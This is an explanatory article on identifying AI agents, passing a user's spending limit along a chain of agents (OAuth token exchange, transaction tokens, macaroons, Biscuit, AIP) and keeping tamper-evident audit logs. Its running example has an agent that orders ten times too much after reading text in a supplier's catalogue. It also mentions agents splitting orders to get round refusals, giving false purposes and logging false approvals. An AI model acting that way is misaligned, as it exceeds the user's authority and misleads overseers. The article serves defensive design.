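Interest in identifying agents has grown quickly in the US government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government had no unified system for identifying them across agencies. The same month, NIST published Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), which makes the case for a strong identity foundation for agents. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

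The best argument for requiring identification is that someone may have to repair the harm an agent causes. If an agent overspends or leaks a confidential document, Flanagan writes, it should help to know which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. Services also have to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones, and Sybil attacks are much harder to limit if every agent can stay anonymous. Users might benefit too, since a service that knows it is dealing with an agent can offer information in a more convenient form.

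Opponents can reply that the worst operators will lie, steal an identity or register a shell company, so the burden will fall mostly on honest users. Identifying an agent also does not settle whether a website should let it in, as Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*. Some services may also want the information for commercial reasons. An agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models, and a website that can recognise such agents can refuse to serve them. Such refusals would be particularly hard on people who use an agent because a disability makes websites difficult to navigate.

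Much of this disagreement comes from treating two requirements as one. Requiring an agent to disclose that it is an agent reduces users' privacy fairly little, though it does make blocking easier. Requiring it to disclose whose agent it is reduces their privacy far more, and is hard to justify for everything an agent does. For example, B should not have to provide more identification than a person with a browser to read a public price list.

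An order on credit is different, because the supplier could lose money. It has good reason to ask who operates B, whether B may spend this much, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The supplier does not need Ana's name, the number of the running copy or the version of the model, but the university does, in records it can connect to the supplier's order number if the two sides disagree about the hundred boxes.

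## How is a person's authority passed along a chain of agents?

The supplier can check that the university operates B and lets it place orders of up to €5,000. It can't see Ana's ceiling of €400, which exists only as a sentence in her message to A. To enforce that ceiling, someone has to write it into a credential, and the limit has to remain in place as the job moves from A to B to the supplier. The two main methods are for a central server to issue a new token at every step, or for each agent to add restrictions to the credential it already holds.

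### OAuth

OAuth, the usual way to give a program limited access to an account, relies on an authorisation server, which logs users in and issues tokens. When A first needs the university's purchasing system, it sends Ana's browser to this server. Ana logs in, reviews the access A has requested and approves it. The server sends A a one-time code through the browser. A proves its own identity, for example with its SVID, and exchanges the code for an access token. The token names Ana as the user and A as the program, and its scope lists the actions that A may take. A includes the token in each request to the purchasing system.

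Ana approved A, but A delegates the job to B. If A gave B its token, B would appear in the records as A, and anyone who stole the token from B could use it too. Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern for a tool to forward an agent's access token to another service, and recommend exchanging the token for a new one.

### Ana's token on its way from A to B

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this exchange. Their document is the IETF standard RFC 8693. In Ana's case it could work like this:

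1. A sends the authorisation server two tokens. The "subject token" is the one that Ana approved, and the "actor token" proves A's own identity. A asks for a token that it can use with B.
2. The server checks both and issues a new token. A calls B with it.
3. B needs to use the university's ordering service. It sends the server the token it received from A as the subject token, along with an actor token of its own.
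4. The server issues another token, which B shows to the ordering service.

With shortened names, the token that A shows to B contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.university.example",
  "aud": "https://agent-b.university.example",
  "exp": 1796376600,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "purchase",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
}
```

The token that B shows to the ordering service contains one more level:

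```
{
  "iss": "https://login.university.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.university.example",
  "exp": 1796376600,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "purchase",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, `aud` identifies the intended recipient, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:30 UTC on 4 December 2026. The subject, `sub`, remains Ana throughout. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, B, and the inner one identifies the previous actor, A.

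This is delegation, because the token still identifies Ana and both agents. If B leaves out its actor token, it can only ask for impersonation, and the new token may identify Ana alone. The authorisation server decides whether to allow impersonation.

The tokens show who is acting for whom, but they don't include Ana's spending limit. A scope is a list of words, and each service defines what those words mean. The university could define a scope such as `purchase-max-400`, and A could request that narrower scope when it exchanges Ana's token. If nobody defines one, the ordering service can check only that B may make purchases.

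### Who vouches for the earlier agents?

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the outer claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The ordering service can therefore refuse an order because B placed it, but not because the job came through A.

Only the authorisation server signs any part of the token, and it takes A's name from the token that B submits. An auditor who reads the chain is therefore relying on the server and on the information the server had when it combined the two tokens. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026) points out that an honest server can sign a history that never happened. The `may_act` claim reduces this risk by naming, in Ana's token, the agents that may act for her, so that the server can reject any others.

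Revoking one token also may not revoke the others in the chain. If Ana withdraws A's access at 09:25, the token that B already holds may keep working until 09:30. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass on revocations.

Several people have proposed ways to fill these gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. The IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a draft from March, adds a separate claim with a verifiable history of each delegation. The proposal by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, is more elaborate. It lets an organisation choose between two kinds of evidence:

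- In a *declared* chain, the authorisation server vouches for the earlier agents, much as it does now.
- In a *verified* chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step. The token carries a running commitment, a hash that depends on all the steps so far, so a later change to one of them would no longer match.

The organisation also chooses whether recipients see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. The university might show its own ordering service both agents but show the supplier only B, in which case the supplier couldn't apply a rule about A. B can also sign an acknowledgement that it accepted the job from A, which would make it harder for B's operator to deny this later. This helps only if somebody keeps the signed proofs, and even a fully verified chain doesn't show whether the order is sensible.

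### Fixing the details of an order

An access token usually works for many requests, which makes a stolen one more dangerous. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a credential for a single transaction. One service in each trust domain issues these tokens, and they last for minutes at most. If A requests one as soon as Ana's message arrives, its main claims might be:

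```
{
  "aud": "university.example",
  "iat": 1796376000,
  "exp": 1796376300,
  "txn": "97e1…",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "purchase.supplies",
  "req_wl": "agent-a",
  "tctx": {
    "product": "pipette tips",
    "quantity": 10,
    "max_total_eur": 400
  }
}
```

The `txn` claim is a unique number for the transaction, and `req_wl` names the workload that asked for the token. Each workload must pass the token on unchanged, so the details under `tctx` stay fixed and B can't change 10 to 100. If the ordering service compares B's order with the token, it will refuse the order for 100 boxes. The draft lets each service decide how to make that comparison.

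B can ask the issuing service for a replacement token with tighter limits or extra details. The service must not widen what the token permits, and must keep the same transaction number, subject and trust domain. It must also preserve the list of workloads that asked for the earlier tokens.

The protection depends on when someone creates the token. If B requested it after reading C's catalogue, the token could fix the quantity at 100, and every later service would preserve the wrong number. The protection also depends on someone translating "ten boxes, no more than €400" into fields. Kasselman and colleagues call Ana's instruction a "mission" and expect the agent to work out in a planning step which permissions it needs, but their draft doesn't specify how. If A's language model translates the instruction, it could write 4,000 instead of 400.

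The basic transaction token has one field for Ana and another for the workload that requested the token. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds fields for an "actor", the agent performing the action, and a "principal", the person or system that started it. By August, the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues had reached consensus in the OAuth working group, which planned to submit it in December for the next stage of approval.

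### From the university to the supplier

Transaction tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, so the supplier can't accept the university's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out how B can cross the boundary:

1. B finds the supplier's authorisation server and asks the university's server for a grant that it can use there.
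2. The university's server issues a short-lived signed grant, addressed to the supplier's server.
3. B presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the university's signature and identifies the subject.
4. The supplier's server issues its own access token, and B uses it to place the order.

The two servers must already trust each other, typically because the supplier has the university's public key. Like SPIFFE federation, this works better with regular suppliers than with shops that B has just found.

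Either server may add, change or remove claims, which protects privacy. For example, the university can replace Ana's name with a customer number that the supplier recognises, and leave out her department. In a similar example in the draft, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. But Ana's €400 reaches the supplier only if both servers preserve it, and they must also agree on what it means, such as whether it includes tax. An auditor needs records from both servers to trace the order back to Ana.

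The draft says the supplier's server should not give B a refresh token, which B could use to get new access tokens after Ana has logged out. By August, the IETF had approved the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, and it was waiting for final editing before publication as a proposed standard.

### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

All of these methods need a server to issue a narrower token. In 2014, researchers including several at Google introduced macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without a server. Macaroons use a keyed hash called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a text and returns a fixed-length value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work out the key from the value.

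Suppose the university gives A a macaroon for purchases, and *K* is a secret key that only the university's ordering service knows:

1. The university computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "orders for Ana's laboratory, up to €5,000"). It gives A the text and *s*₀.
2. A adds the line "at most €400" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most €400").
3. A sends B both lines and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
4. B shows all this to the ordering service. The service starts from *K*, repeats both calculations and checks that it gets *s*₁. It then checks that the order satisfies every line.

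If B deletes A's line, it has to show *s*₀, which it never received and can't calculate from *s*₁. If B adds "at most €5,000", it can compute a valid *s*₂, but the order must still satisfy the €400 line. B can therefore tighten the limit but not loosen it. A still has *s*₀ and can use the original limit, so the restriction binds only B and anyone B passes the macaroon to.

The supplier would need *K* to check the macaroon without help, but *K* would also let it create new macaroons. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that this makes every verifier a potential forger.

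Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public keys to avoid the problem. The university signs the first block of text together with a temporary public key, and gives A the matching private key. To narrow the token, A creates another temporary key pair, writes "at most €400" beside the new public key, and signs both with the private key it received. A gives B the longer token and the new private key, but keeps the old private key. The supplier can check the first signature with the university's public key and the second with the public key in the first block. B can't use the token without A's block, because that would require the private key that A kept.

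Neither a macaroon nor a Biscuit necessarily shows who added a restriction. Anyone who held the macaroon could have computed the next hash, and a temporary key in a Biscuit doesn't identify its owner. Both are also bearer tokens unless the designer adds proof of possession.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's paper, published in March 2026, describes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which adds agents' names and a record of each delegation to Biscuit. A token for Ana's order might contain three blocks:

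| Block | Who signs it | Illustrative contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ana's system | A may buy laboratory supplies for up to €400, with at most three delegations, until 09:50 |
| Delegation | A | B may buy pipette tips for up to €400, in order to restock the laboratory |
| Completion (optional) | B | B placed the order, with its cost and a hash of the result |

Each agent signs with its own key. A long-lived agent publishes its key on its operator's domain, while a short-lived one can use the key itself as its name. Every delegation must include a purpose, and the check fails if a block grants more authority than the one before it. Jobs with only one step can use a simpler format, an ordinary signed token.

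Prakash wrote the software in Python and Rust and measured it on a single computer:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a one-step token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Added size per delegation | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Checking a token with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Added time for a tool call | 0.22 ms for a one-step token, 0.18 ms for a chained token |
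| Added time when one agent delegates to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

The last figure is an average of only ten runs, but checking signatures almost certainly takes far less time than running the model. The tests don't cover delays between distant data centres or heavy traffic.

The security results need more caution. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the purpose empty, break rules that AIP itself introduces. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence because the checks are fixed. An agent could still pass the purpose check with a false purpose, and misuse within the permitted scope falls outside the threat model. The completion block is B's own account of what it did,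 unless A or an outside party signs it too.

Prakash did not compare AIP with a working OAuth system, but lists doing so as a next step. The paper also states that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but RFC 8693 provides nested `act` claims to record it. A server need not include these claims, and the earlier agents do not sign them.

### Statements that the user signs

In AIP, Ana's system signs the first block. Ana could also sign with a key on her own phone or laptop, which would give the supplier evidence from her as well as from the university's servers.

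South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of delegation in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their framework extends OAuth with three tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. They also discuss verifiable credentials as a way to carry the same information. Ana could issue A a credential that permits it to buy pipette tips for up to €400. A could then issue B a credential that refers to Ana's, and B would show both to the verifier, which would check the two signatures and confirm that B's limit is no higher than A's. The paper also proposes ways to turn permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a program can enforce and a person can audit, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave open.

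Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea to shopping. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a "mandate" is a signed statement of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, they sign a *cart mandate* with the exact items and price. If they will be away, they sign an *intent mandate* beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. The payment network receives a *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

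With a cart mandate, Ana would have seen 100 boxes for €3,800 before signing. With an intent mandate for €400, the supplier or the payment company could have compared the price with her limit and refused. In both cases, the supplier would have a statement signed by Ana, so she would give up some privacy in return for stronger evidence.

### What a €400 limit would have changed

Suppose the supplier checks the limit in whichever credential B presents. The hundred boxes cost €3,800, but B could also buy them as ten orders of ten boxes at €380 each:

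| Limit in the credential | One order for €3,800 | Ten orders for €380 each |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 per order | Accepts it | Accepts all ten |
| €400 per order | Refuses it | Accepts all ten |
| €400 in total, with a running count | Refuses it | Accepts one and refuses nine |

The narrower credential would have stopped the order that B placed. But a limit on each order wouldn't stop an agent that split the purchase, whether because of the text in the catalogue or as a way round a refusal. To stop that, the supplier or the university has to count what B has already spent. AIP doesn't do this, because its budget is only a ceiling written into each token. The verifier confirms only that the number is not negative, so the surrounding software has to compare it with the price and add up the spending. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps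 in authorising agents, along with enforcing the rules at the moment an agent uses a tool.

A low limit also has no effect if B can order without the narrowed credential. B still has its standing permission to spend €5,000, and if the supplier accepts that alone, B can order the hundred boxes without mentioning Ana. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a person who may not have that authority. To prevent it, the university could remove B's standing permission and require a credential tied to a particular job for every order.

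### Comparing the methods

| | Token exchange | Transaction tokens | Macaroons | Biscuit and AIP | Statements signed by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the authority? | The authorisation server | The service that issues them | Any holder | Any holder | The user, or an agent that issues a further credential |
| Can a recipient check it offline? | Yes, if it can read the token and has the server's public key | Yes, within the trust domain | Only with the secret key | Yes, once it has the public keys | Yes, apart from checking for revocation |
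| How does the authority end early? | The server revokes the token, though tokens already exchanged may survive | It usually just expires, within minutes | The issuer's service can refuse it | AIP relies mainly on expiry within an hour | The issuer revokes the credential, if the format allows it |
| What does the recipient learn? | Whatever the server includes | The user and the details of the transaction | Every restriction | Every block, including the agents' names in AIP | The user's identifier and limits, unless selective disclosure hides some |
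| Can a middle agent remove or alter a link? | Not in a signed token, but it may be able to request one that omits its name | No, though the issuing service can replace the token | It can add restrictions but not remove earlier ones | It can add blocks but not remove earlier ones | It can withhold a statement but not alter it |

For work inside the university, transaction tokens are probably the best fit. The university already controls a server that can issue them, and they name Ana and prevent the order's details from being changed. Biscuit is more attractive if B often starts short-lived sub-agents, because B can narrow a token's permissions for each one without waiting for a server. Biscuit's weakness is revocation, because although AIP documents can point to a list of revoked keys, Prakash's software does not enforce checks against it.

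### Asking Ana during the task

A strict limit can also block an order that Ana wants. If the price of ten boxes has risen to €410, A needs a way to ask her for €10 more.

Kasselman and colleagues allow the authorisation server to require the user's explicit confirmation. The agent can use a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the server requests Ana's approval through a separate channel, such as an app on her phone, and issues a token only if she approves. The agent never handles her login details.

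Many agents ask for confirmation on their own screens, with a button such as "Place this order". The draft forbids an agent to treat such a confirmation alone as sufficient authorisation. The agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorisation server before using a protected service. The rule is sound because the ordering service can't check a click that happened inside A's program. A could also have a fault that makes it show Ana an order for ten boxes and send one for 100.

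CIBA has a drawback. The agent has to start the process, but the need for approval may become clear only when a service receives the request. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this may require further design work. Another draft at the IETF starts with the service instead. In Ana's case:

1. B asks the ordering service for 100 boxes at €3,800.
2. The service replies with a challenge that identifies this operation.
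3. B takes the challenge to the authorisation server, which asks Ana.
4. If she approves, the server issues a transaction token for the operation, and B shows it to the ordering service.

Ana would presumably refuse, and B would receive no token. If she approved without reading the message, the token would be just as valid, so it is unclear whether an approval shows informed consent.

### Existing standards or new protocols?

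Kasselman and colleagues built their framework, AIMS, from existing standards because they think too many groups are solving the same problems separately. They warn that this leads to incompatible products and duplicated work. A common framework can also show what existing standards lack, so that new standards address only those gaps.

In *Agent Auth Protocol* (2026), Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes starting again with a new protocol called AAuth. An agent signs every request with HTTP Message Signatures, so AAuth needs no bearer tokens or shared secrets. It verifies the agent's identity as well as the user's, and combines authentication and authorisation in one procedure. A service could at first ask for only enough identification to prevent abuse, and ask for full authorisation later.

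The other proposal called AAuth, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth, so it is closer to AIMS than its name suggests. It is for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the agent can't send the user to a browser login page.

AIMS and AAuth are both still drafts. The eleventh revision of *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) appeared on 25 September without the backing of a working group. In March, Prakash criticised AIMS because its authorisation section was still a placeholder, but the July draft of AIMS covers access tokens, transaction tokens, cross-domain access and human approval in detail.

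Several of the parts AIMS combines are themselves drafts, so it is less settled than the phrase "existing standards" implies. The OAuth group is also considering some of what Hardt wants. OAuth already has one way to tie a token to a key, and Flanagan reports that the group discussed another on 14 September, based on the same HTTP Message Signatures as AAuth. The group may not adopt it, but if it does, addressing Hardt's objection to bearer tokens will no longer require a new protocol.

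Prakash's objections would remain. OAuth needs an authorisation server in every trust domain, with trust between them arranged beforehand, and a holder can't narrow a token by itself. Neither is much of a problem for the university and its regular suppliers, which can run the servers and exchange keys once. The objections matter more when B deals with an unfamiliar shop or starts a sub-agent that runs for thirty seconds, and the case for new protocols is strongest there.

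## How can the record of actions be protected from later changes?

Signed requests and delegation numbers help an auditor only if they are still in the record when a dispute begins. The university both runs B and keeps its log. If the order for 100 boxes becomes embarrassing, an administrator could delete it, move it to before Ana's request, or show the auditor and the supplier different versions of the log in which every signature is valid.

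*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Slowdown is probably not the reason, because checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in the paper's tests.

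### Signed entries and hash chains

If B signs each log entry, an administrator who doesn't have B's key can't change "100 boxes" to "10 boxes". But the administrator can still delete the whole entry, because no other entry depends on it.

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

- *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ H("Ana asks for 10 boxes")), where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value
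- *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ H("B reads C's catalogue"))
- *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ H("B orders 100 boxes"))
- *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ H("Supplier accepts"))

If someone deletes the third entry, the chain no longer ends in *h*₄. Anyone who kept a copy of *h*₄ can detect the deletion by repeating the calculation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that links records this way with SHA-256 and makes signatures optional.

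A chain alone doesn't stop the university from rewriting its own log, because the university can delete the entry and recompute every later hash in moments. Signatures don't prevent this either if the university controls the signing keys. The highest level in the ranking by Nian and colleagues has the same weakness. Someone outside the university needs a copy of an earlier hash to detect a rewrite.

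### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. If the log has 1,048,576 entries and the supplier has only the latest hash, the supplier needs the hash of every later entry to confirm that one order is in the log. That is about 524,000 hashes on average, or 16.8 MB.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much cheaper. In a log with eight entries, the university hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and the university signs it. If B's order is entry 6, the supplier checks it as follows:

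1. The supplier hashes entry 6.
2. It combines the result with the hash of entry 5, which the university provides, and hashes the pair.
3. It combines that result with the hash covering entries 7 and 8, and hashes again.
4. It combines that result with the hash covering entries 1 to 4, hashes once more, and compares the answer with the signed root.

The three hashes the university provided are an *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a proof for the large log needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

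A *consistency proof* shows that the university has only added entries since an earlier root was computed. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries. The university now provides the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the old root together with this hash and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. For the large log, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

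### Witnesses

The university could still keep two trees, one with the order for 100 boxes and one without it. The auditor and the supplier would each receive valid proofs, but for different roots. They would discover this only if they compared roots.

Outside witnesses can compare roots on readers' behalf. A witness is an organisation that signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. Readers reject any root with too few witness signatures. Suppose readers require four signatures from five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, getting two conflicting roots accepted takes at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

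A higher *k* also makes the log easier to interrupt. If four of five witnesses are required, the university can't publish a new root when two are offline. The witnesses need to be independent, so five departments of the same university would add little protection. Witnesses handle only hashes, so they don't need to see what Ana bought.

### Receipts, and actions that nobody recorded

If B places an order and never logs it, the tree will still be consistent and the witnesses will still sign its root, so the log won't reveal the omission. This is one reason to have the other party keep records too. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) separates the store of records from the agent because an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

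With receipts, B signs the order and the supplier replies with a signed statement containing the order's hash. Each side then holds the other's signature. If the university deletes its entry, the supplier can still produce the order B signed. Numbering the orders between the two sides also helps an auditor notice missing ones, such as order 18 when only 17 and 19 are on record.

One side has to sign first, and the other could take that signature and never reply. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a fair exchange of signatures without a trusted third party. In ordinary trade, the university can refuse to pay an invoice that comes without a receipt.

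Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a version in which two interacting agents send their records to each other's stores over their existing connection. They note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

Receipts don't help if the two parties collude, or if only one party is involved, as when B copies a confidential file on its own machine. They may also leave out the evidence that matters most to Ana. A supplier-signed copy of the catalogue page would show that the passage was there, but the supplier has little reason to provide one.

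### PeerReview

Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel combined several of these defences in *PeerReview* (2007), a system for detecting faulty computers in a network. It works roughly like this:

1. Each computer keeps a hash chain of all the messages it sends and receives.
2. It attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to every message. The recipient returns a signed acknowledgement, which commits it to having logged the message.
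3. Computers forward the signed hashes they receive to the sender's witnesses, which check that all of them fit a single log.
4. The witnesses regularly fetch the new log entries. They run a reference copy of the computer's program on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones.
5. If the outputs differ, the log is evidence of a fault, which anyone can confirm by running the same replay. If the computer refuses to hand over its log, the others suspect it until it does.

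PeerReview guarantees that if a computer misbehaves in a way that affects a correct computer, the correct computers will eventually expose the faulty one or suspect it permanently. It also guarantees that nobody can produce valid evidence against a correct computer or keep it under suspicion forever. Neither guarantee sets a time limit, and PeerReview detects faults but does not prevent them.

The guarantees assume that messages between correct computers eventually arrive, that every computer has one certified key, and that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Each faulty computer must also have at least one correct witness. Without one, it may escape detection, although it still can't make a correct computer look faulty. Every program must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs in the same order always produce the same outputs.

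The last assumption is a problem for agents, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Turning the randomness off does not always make their replies repeatable. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) did this with a large Qwen model, gave it the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, because rounding errors varied with the number of other requests the server was handling. Their modified software produced 1,000 identical replies, so exact replay is possible in principle. But a witness would also need the same model weights and compatible software and hardware, and the company that hosts B's model may not share the weights or may have retired the model.

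A more practical method is to log each of the model's replies and treat it as an input. The witness can then run the rest of B's program and check that it sent exactly the order in the logged reply. This check would detect a bug that turned 10 into 100 after the model replied. It wouldn't show that the logged reply came from the model, unless the company hosting the model had signed the reply.

PeerReview tests whether a computer followed its program. Even a perfect replay of the model would have found no fault in Ana's case, because B followed its program and would have ordered 100 boxes again given the same catalogue passage.

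### What the AIMS draft requires

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be durable and tamper-evident, but AIMS doesn't specify a hash chain, a hash tree or any other method. It also leaves each organisation to decide how long to keep the records, though legal duties may set a minimum.

The draft lists seven things that audit events must record. For Ana's order, they might look like this:

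| Required field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://university.example/ns/purchasing/sa/agent-b` |
| Delegated subject (the user or system the agent acts for), if any | Ana |
| Resource or tool | The university's ordering service |
| Action requested, and the authorisation decision | Order 100 boxes for €3,800; allowed |
| Time, and a number linking related events | 4 December 2026, 09:31; request 2207 |
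| Security checks or risk level that influenced the decision | B's process matched its registration entry |
| Any later correction or withdrawal of access, and its cause | The university suspended B's ordering permission after the delivery arrived |

These fields would let an auditor establish that B placed the order under Ana's name and that the ordering service allowed it. They don't include her €400 ceiling, the ten boxes she asked for, A's part in the job, or the catalogue passage. The seven fields are mandatory, but the draft only recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including delegated authority and intermediate calls.

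Nian and colleagues prove that when a program checks a log against a rule, the result is "undecidable", rather than "complied" or "violated", if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule needs. This holds however many events the log contains. For example, the rule "no order may exceed the requester's limit" needs both the price and the limit. With only the seven fields in the table, the university couldn't check B's order against this rule, so it should add Ana's limit to the log.

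A more detailed log is also more dangerous if it leaks. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing advice to log a token's number or hash instead of the token, because a thief could use a logged token.

### The AUDIT session and SCITT

If the university and the supplier keep their logs in different formats, an auditor may struggle to connect them. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to prepare a working group on this problem. According to the request, existing logs, traces and authorisation systems each record part of what happened, but they have no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegations, the permissions at each moment and the resulting actions across organisations.

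The IETF declined the proposal on 6 July, according to its record of the request. The subject still got a 90-minute session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda listed three use cases: end users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. It excluded presentations of proposed solutions and included half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. Such a session can't create a working group by itself, because the IETF's steering group has to approve a charter.

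Kühlewind and Birkholz's example of the end-user case involves the same problem that Ana has with A, B and C. Someone asks their agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. Without linked records, they can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

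In the proposed architecture, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own behaviour. A shared "audit context" travels with the requests and contains a trace number, references to earlier events, and the names of the acting party and the party it acts for. The charter proposed in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kuehlewind, 2026) includes extensions to HTTP, OAuth or token formats to carry this information. In reply, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Many chains would need that guidance, since static keys are still common.

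For the log itself, the architecture relies on another IETF project, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which began with records about software. The university would sign a statement such as "B ordered 100 boxes" and send it to a transparency service, preferably one run by another organisation. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt proving that the statement is in the log. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check them without contacting the service, so the university can't later deny that the statement existed.

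A SCITT receipt doesn't show that the statement is true. If B had recorded "Ana approved 100 boxes", the service could have issued a receipt for that too. Kühlewind and Birkholz make both the transparency log and attestation optional, so an organisation could follow the architecture and still ask others to trust records that it alone controls.

Linking records also adds to the privacy risk that Flanagan describes, because someone reading them can more easily piece together what an agent's user was doing. The university can reduce this risk by putting only salted hashes in a shared log and keeping the readable records itself. It could then delete Ana's details without breaking the hash chain or tree.

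### How long a signature remains good evidence

Suppose B signed the order at 09:31 with a key whose certificate expired at 10:30. An auditor can still verify the signature six months later, because expiry doesn't affect the mathematical check. But the university vouched for the key only until 10:30, so the auditor needs to know whether B signed before then. The time written in the order is weak evidence, since anyone with the key could have signed later and written an earlier time.

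To show that a signature existed by a certain time, B can send a hash of the signed order to a trusted timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. A witnessed Merkle root that covers the order can also show this if the witnesses record when they signed the root. To show that the order isn't older than it appears, B can include something in it that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest witnessed root. If the order contains the root from 09:00 and is covered by the root from 10:00, B must have signed it between those times.

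| What happens later | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| B's certificate expires | A timestamp from before it expired |
| The university retires the key that signed B's certificate | An archived copy of the old public key, with evidence that it belonged to the university |
| A thief copies B's private key | A timestamp from before the theft |
| The timestamping service's own certificate is about to expire | A new timestamp covering the order, the certificates and the old timestamp |
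| Someone breaks the signature scheme | A timestamp from before the break, protected by a scheme that is still secure |

Short-lived certificates make live connections safer but make archiving harder. A SPIFFE trust bundle is meant for checking current credentials, so the university has to save each old bundle with the records that depend on it. Timestamps make it harder for the university to disown an order by claiming that B's key leaked. If it reports a leak at noon, orders with earlier timestamps remain credible unless it can show that the leak happened sooner.

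### If someone breaks a signature scheme

A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones for RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes that many certificates use today. Its owner could then forge an order from B and date it 2026. Quantum computers threaten hash functions such as SHA-256 much less, so if several archives had copied the log's root before the keys were broken, an auditor could still use those copies to tell the real orders from later forgeries.

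Old signatures can remain reliable after their signature scheme is broken, if someone prepares beforehand. Encrypted messages can't be protected this way, because an eavesdropper can store them today and decrypt them once the encryption scheme fails.

The main replacement for today's digital signatures is ML-DSA, a US standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST published it in August 2024. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft from November 2024, NIST proposed disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

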